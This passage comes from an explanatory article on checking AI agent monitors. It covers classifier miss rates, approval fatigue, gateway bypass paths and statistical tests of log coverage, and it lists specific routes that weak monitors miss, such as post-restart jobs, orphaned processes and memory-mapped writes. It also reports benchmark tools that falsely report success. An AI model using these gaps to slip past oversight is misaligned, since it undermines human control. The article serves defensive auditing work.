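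The August update reports lower miss rates on other tests. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with paid testers. On artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project. The update reports no new false-alarm rate for ordinary work.

Results can be much worse on ambiguous requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an early test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were file edits that skipped the classifier. The classifier also checks only tool calls, not the system calls that follow, so it could miss harm hidden inside an unfamiliar program, which AgentBouncer might catch.

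### Asking a person each time

A careful person may have information that the classifier lacks, such as which database is live. But people who get many similar approval requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier report. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, because most requests are probably safe.

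Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier than a typical case of overreach. The study still shows that an approval prompt can provide very little protection, particularly late in a session.

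People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they review a single action. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although some of the plans are probably rejected for quality rather than safety. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That review is more likely to work if they haven't already approved many harmless commands that day.

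### What gets through in 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents attempt 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. With the full classifier's published miss rate of 17% and false-alarm rate of 0.4%,

harmful actions that pass = 20 × 0.17 = 3.4

legitimate actions blocked = 9,980 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The classifier stops 16.6 harmful actions on average, so only about 29% of its 57 or so blocks are correct. The same calculation for other checks gives:

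| Check | Harmful actions that pass, out of 20 | Legitimate actions interrupted, out of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| A person approves each action, with the testers' catch rate | 17.3 | 9,980 |
| Fast filter alone | 1.3 | 848 |
| Full classifier | 3.4 | 40 |

Automatic blocks take less of the user's time than approval prompts. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. The user is notified only if the agent has to ask, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When a person approves every action, even ten seconds per prompt adds up to almost 28 hours over about 10,000 prompts.

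The number of harmful actions that pass matters less if someone can undo them. Suppose 15 of the 20 are changes to files in a copy, and the other five are irreversible. The developer can still discard the changes to the copy during the final review. On average, 0.85 of the irreversible actions would pass the classifier. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

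If the agents attempt 100 irreversible actions in total, including those five, a person could review just these 100 instead of all 10,000. If the reviewer caught half of the harmful actions that the classifier missed, about 0.4 harmful actions would still get through on average. If the company also withheld the credentials needed for four of the five harmful actions, the average would fall below 0.1.

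## Testing a claim that monitoring is complete

The estimates for 10,000 actions hold only if every action reaches the check. When a vendor or a company's own engineers say that "all agent actions are monitored", they may mean only the tool calls in a harness log, which can leave out everything the agent's scripts do. The first step is therefore to find out what the claim covers, before testing it.

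### Questions to ask first

| Question | An answer that sounds complete | What it could leave out in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions? | Every tool call | The files that the package's installation scripts opened |
| At which layer? | The harness | What each command did after it started |
| On which systems? | The developer's machine | The download, as the cloud service recorded it |
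| With what known exceptions? | None | Whatever nobody has looked for |

A team that says its monitoring misses nothing should worry the reader most, because an agent with a shell can affect so much that teams that look for gaps usually find some.

A log can include every action and still lack necessary details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the share of necessary details kept for each recorded action. A log that notes every database call but omits the query and the returned data has perfect coverage of those calls but poor fidelity. In the invoice case, such a log would show that the agent contacted the customer database, but not whose records it took.

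A missing detail can also make a rule impossible to check. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent asked before downloading the records, however many events it contains. Nian and colleagues therefore allow a third result, "undecidable", alongside "complied" and "violated".

They propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that briefly answers six questions: which actions the system records, which phases of a run the record covers, which rules can be checked against it, who can be held responsible based on it, what protects it from changes, and what happens when logs are missing. Their example card is for Aegis, their own program that checks tool calls before they run. According to the card, Aegis doesn't record full chains of delegation between agents and has no built-in way to recover missing logs. A buyer who knows about these gaps can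 act on them, for instance by keeping a second log elsewhere.

### How 123 monitored paths became 43 out of 59

A precise number can make a coverage claim look stronger than it is. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system that runs agents as sandboxed programs. An agent can affect things outside its sandbox only by calling one of a fixed set of host functions, which pass each request to the gateway for a decision.

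The April 2026 version of the paper reported 123 paths from an agent to the system, all of which went through the gateway. Son started from the 15 host functions in the definition of the sandbox's interface. For each function, the test listed the combinations of argument types and the error branches that led to a side effect, about eight per function. A counter in the gateway went up by one with each call to the check. The test ran every path, and each raised the counter exactly once.

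In July 2026, Son withdrew that claim and published a recount. It found 59 paths, of which 43 went through the gateway and 16 did not:

| Paths | Number |
|---|---|
| Go through the gateway | 43 |
| Bypass it, but only read information | 5 |
| Bypass it, but only compute a result | 5 |
| Bypass it and reach stored data or messages | 6 |

The last six (put, fetch, kv_set, kv_get, send_msg and recv_msg) are system calls from ring 3, the processor mode in which ordinary programs run. Son plans to route them through the gateway and, until then, limits the claim of complete checking to the host functions and the MCP tools. Son says a sandboxed agent cannot make system calls itself. The six paths therefore matter if an agent can get a program outside the sandbox to act for it.

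The original count drew its list of paths from the interface where Son had placed the checks, so the list could not include a route outside that interface. More testing of the same kind would not have fixed this. A list of paths has to start from everything that can change the system, including parts the monitor's designer did not consider.

The correction also shows how much a coverage figure depends on what counts as a path. The total fell from 123 paths to 59, even though the recount included another layer. The gateway covers 73% of the 59, or 88% excluding the ten that only read or compute. Readers should therefore ask for the list of paths as well as the percentage.

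Routing a tool call through a check also doesn't guarantee the right decision. In Son's revised test on 101 tool calls, the gateway allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones.

Son corrected several other figures at the same time. The April version listed the delay from the gateway's simpler checks as 65.3 microseconds, but Son had kept no record of that measurement, and its listed parts did not add up to the total. The new measurement was 11.3 microseconds. Although this correction made the system look better, it is still a good reason to ask for the raw results behind any coverage figure.

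### Planting known effects

The most direct test is to cause harmless effects on purpose and count how many the monitor records. A scripted program should replace the model so that the tester controls exactly what happens. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) checks its detectors this way, comparing their reports with what the scripted agent has fixed in advance about each run.

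The plants should cover every channel in the inventory, and several routes within each channel. The less obvious routes are the most informative:

| Channel | Harmless effect | A route that a weak monitor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Change one line in a marked file | A script that reaches the file through a link |
| Credentials | Read a fake token | A package's installation script |
| Processes | Start a program that only waits | A child process whose parent has already ended |
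| Schedules | Schedule a job that writes down the time | A job that first runs after a restart |
| Network | Send random text to the tester's own server | A UDP message |
| Cloud service | Read an invented invoice | A copied token on a second machine |

The tester needs to decide beforehand what counts as a detection. For example, the record might have to identify the changed file and the session responsible within an hour. The monitor's operators should not know when the planted side effects will occur, or they may watch more closely than usual. If the monitor raises alarms, the test should also include ordinary runs with nothing planted, since a monitor that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

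Suppose the monitor catches all n plants. Its miss rate p could still be above zero, because a monitor that misses a few effects can get through a short test by luck. The chance of that is

P(all n caught) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest miss rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 5% with 60 plants and about 1% with 300.

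Drug researchers use the same rule of three when a trial finds no case of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. A trial can report no side effects because its methods would not have detected any. Planting side effects avoids that problem if the tester separately confirms that each one happened.

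Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test. If those attacks were a random sample of the ones it will face, its miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. But they were a curated set, so even that bound applies only to attacks of the same kinds.

The bound also assumes that the plants are independent. A tester who writes the same file 300 times learns almost nothing about scheduled jobs. Agent-Warden's 120 identical test runs do not support a bound for other sequences.

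Each channel needs its own bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug-safety specialists applying the rule to separate age groups in a similar way. If the tester spreads 60 plants evenly over six channels, each channel gets ten. Even if the monitoring catches all ten, the miss rate for that channel could plausibly be as high as 26%. Supporting a 5% bound in every channel takes about 60 plants per channel, or 360 in total.

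A single missed side effect disproves a claim that the monitor records all of them. It is also more useful than the percentage caught, because the tester knows exactly which route the monitor failed to record and can have the gap fixed.

### Comparing two monitors

Testers can plant only the effects they can imagine an agent causing, so a second test uses the agent's real work to estimate how many effects no monitor recorded. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many animals in a second catch are already marked.

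Suppose the harness log identifies 40 changes to files during a week, and the operating-system record identifies 90. Thirty-six changes appear in both. The operating-system record therefore caught 36 of the 40 changes in the harness log, or 90%. If it also caught 90% of all the changes, there were 100:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 90) / 36 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the two monitors' counts and m is the number they share. Together the monitors recorded 40 + 90 − 36 = 94 different changes, so about six appear in neither record. This estimate is rough because the counts are small. A standard 95% interval runs up to about 108 changes in total, or 14 unrecorded ones.

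The calculation assumes that a change missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other. This is often false for monitors of the same agent. For example, a script that changes hundreds of files in a second appears as only one command in the harness log, and the same burst may overload the operating-system recorder. Both logs then contain the same easily recorded changes and miss the same difficult ones. The large overlap in recorded changes makes both monitors look more thorough than they are, so the estimate is too low.

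In the extreme case, the gap does not affect the estimate. If the week also included 50 changes made by a route that neither monitor covers, the counts would still be 40, 90 and 36. The formula would still give 100, but the true total would be 150.

Such a link can be strong, as it is between two detectors of AI-written text from the same developer. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that one of them, Pangram 4, missed 36% of the texts that the other, an open model, had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had identified. Suppose two agent monitors had the same relationship, and the first caught 80 of 100 effects. The second would miss about 7 of the remaining 20, but the formula would estimate that both missed only about 0.5. Two products from one vendor, or two logs that pass through the same server, are therefore a poor choice for this test.

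The estimate can also be too high. If one monitor mainly records files and the other mainly records network connections, they will record few of the same effects because they cover different channels, and this small overlap will inflate the estimate of how much they miss. It is better to compare monitors within one channel that both are supposed to cover.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method on a system that actually lost records. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system while a script shut down the two relays that carried the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, about 7% of the actions in a run did not appear in any log. Theodoro combined the two activity logs into one list and compared it with a record of the system's final state.

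The resulting 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly because of timing problems on the test computer. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls to just under 90%, and the results no longer show that the rate meets Theodoro's 90% target.

Including the record of the final state made the estimate more accurate. When Theodoro used only the two activity logs, whose relays had failed together, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The estimate was 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. The final state also lacks anything that a later action overwrote or undid, but relay failures don't cause those gaps, so the two kinds of record tend to miss different actions.

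Other experiments, in which Theodoro removed records from complete logs, show how easily the method fails:

- **Inexact matching.** When the logs had no shared identifier, Theodoro matched records by what each action had done. In one of two environments, the interval then contained the true number only 40% of the time.
- **A route that no log itemises.** With a tool that ran many actions in one call, and logs that recorded only the call, the figure was 76%.
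- **Loss that depends on the action.** When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state did not show, it was 19%.

In the last case the intervals were barely wider than before, so the error could not be detected from the result. Theodoro concludes that one has to examine how the logs work to tell whether the method applies, because the estimate looks no different when the method fails. If a trusted component already numbers every action, reading its last number is simpler than making an estimate.

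### Comparing the logs with the system itself

The third test compares the logs with snapshots of the system taken before and after a run. A program that does not depend on the monitor must take the snapshots, preferably on a machine that nobody else is using.

The earlier comparison of the invoice agent's files found 225 changes. Suppose the operating-system record contains only 219 of them. The six missing changes disprove the claim that the monitor records every file change, and their paths may show why it missed them. If a logged change left no trace on the disk, the log may still be correct, because the agent may have created a file and then deleted it. But the log may also have recorded a tool's report of a change that never took place.

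The snapshots need to include state that is easy to overlook. When Kovalenko and Redchych compared the state before and after each function in their benchmark, they found one whose only effect was to change the current folder, which the benchmark's official checker never compares. A deletion that runs in the wrong folder can destroy a project, and a snapshot limited to files would miss the folder change that caused the damage.

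A before-and-after comparison misses some effects, as with the cloud token. In Theodoro's sessions, only about 60% of the actions were visible in the final state. This share is not typical, because the tasks deliberately included many corrections and reversals.

### When a tool misreports what it changed

Agents usually learn whether an action worked from the tool's reply, and harness logs usually rely on the same reply. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked the replies and descriptions of 34 state-changing tools in four agent benchmarks. They turned each description into a contract, a list of conditions that a program can test. For three benchmarks, a checker then ran each tool in a fresh environment and compared the state before and after the call. For the fourth, MedAgentBench, they read the code.

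They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in scoring code. These are the seven tool defects:

| Benchmark | Action | Expected effect | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Write to a patient's record | The tool reports that the write succeeded | Writes nothing |
| τ²-bench | Add data to a phone line | Only active lines qualify | Also adds data to suspended lines, and bills for it |
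| τ²-bench | Cancel a flight booking | The seats become free again | Leaves the seats taken |
| AgentDojo | Change a scheduled payment | The user can stop it from recurring | Ignores that change but reports an update |
| AgentDojo | Reserve a rental car | The booking has an end time | Confirms the end time without storing it |
| AgentDojo | Invite someone to Slack | The person gets an email | Sends no email |
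| MM-ToolSandbox | List entries in a payment app | The user chooses the sort order | Ignores the choice |

The scoring defect is in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. The benchmark does not carry out writes, as its developers had disclosed in their paper, but the agent receives a message that the write was "executed successfully". The scoring code checks for that message. None of the 150 tasks that require a write is scored by reading the record back, so the published success rates on these tasks measure whether the agent sent a request with the right contents.

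The scoring code in τ²-bench could give full marks to a solution that relied on a defect in a tool. Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 reference solutions that add data to a phone line and inserted steps to suspend the line before and resume it afterwards. The tool should have rejected the request to add data to a suspended line, but the benchmark gave all 1,120 modified solutions full marks. After the tool was repaired, all 1,120 failed. None of the original reference solutions uses a suspended line, so this doesn't show that any published score is wrong.

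The audit supports a defect rate only for AgentDojo, where at least 5 of the 25 state-changing tools did not match their descriptions. Two of these were a tool for updating a user's details and one for cancelling calendar events, which left cancelled events in the calendar's listings. In the other benchmarks, the researchers had chosen some tools because they already knew of a defect, so the total of seven does not indicate how common such defects are. All 34 tools are simulations, and real services may match their descriptions more or less often.

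The words "at least" are important here because the checker misses many faults. Of the 51 faults the researchers planted in the real benchmark tools, the checker detected 11, missed 33 and could not score the other seven. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract already had a condition that covered the fault, but no test call exposed the fault. A monitor can fail in the same way. Having a rule about scheduled jobs is no evidence that the monitor detects them until someone tests it by scheduling one.

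A tester who plants a cloud request should check the cloud account to confirm that the request succeeded before counting the result. If the tool falsely reported success, a log entry for the request would look like a detection of something that never happened.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system as it was when tested. Son's interface, for example, grew from 15 host functions to 18 between April and July 2026. Testers have to regenerate the list of paths whenever a function or an error branch is added.

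| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, package source or tool server | The inventory from that entry onwards, and plants through the new routes |
| An updated model | The comparison of monitors and the before-and-after check, on real tasks |
| A new credential or wider permissions | The inventory, and plants in every system the agent can now reach |
| A new version of the harness, operating system or monitor | All the planted effects |
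| An outage or a gap in the logs | The before-and-after check for that period |

Changing the model can change how much a monitor misses, even if the tools and permissions stay the same, because the new model may use them differently. Theodoro predicted that an agent would put 5% to 30% of its actions through a tool that ran many actions in one call. The agent put 86% through it, and a second model put 97%. A monitor that did not list the individual actions in those calls could look adequate with one model and miss nearly everything with another.

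Some changes happen without the developer's knowledge, such as an update to a remote tool or a colleague's decision to widen a role. A coverage claim should therefore also have an expiry date.

### A short coverage statement

An honest statement has to be specific enough for a reader to prove it wrong. Suppose the invoice agent works on a copy of the project and may read ten anonymised invoices in the cloud account. A recorder in the kernel covers the agent and every process it starts. With invented test results, the developer's statement could look like this:

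| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Agent and systems | The invoice agent, with the model and harness versions listed, on one Linux machine and one cloud account |
| Effects recorded | Files opened or changed, programs started, schedules changed, network connections, and requests for invoices |
| Layer | System calls on the machine, and the cloud service's own log |
| Detail | Time, process, session, and the file or address, but not the contents |
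| Protection | The log goes to a second machine that the agent cannot reach. Two administrators can edit it |
| Known exceptions | Jobs that run after a restart, changes to files through memory mapping, and the contents of messages to the model's server and the package registry |
| Test | 60 planted effects in each of five channels. The monitor recorded every effect involving files, processes, network connections and the cloud account, but missed 12 of the 60 scheduled jobs, all of which ran after a restart |
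| Supported miss rate | Up to about 5% in each of the four channels without a miss, for the kinds of effect planted |
| If recording stops | The harness stops the agent |
| Expiry | After three months, or when a tool, model, permission or monitor changes |

If the developer doesn't know an answer, the entry should read "not known". Readers may assume that a blank means there is no problem.

A one-sentence summary of the monitoring should still include the exceptions: "We record the files, programs and connections that the invoice agent uses on this machine, but not the contents of its messages, the changes it makes to files through memory mapping, or what its scheduled jobs do after a restart."
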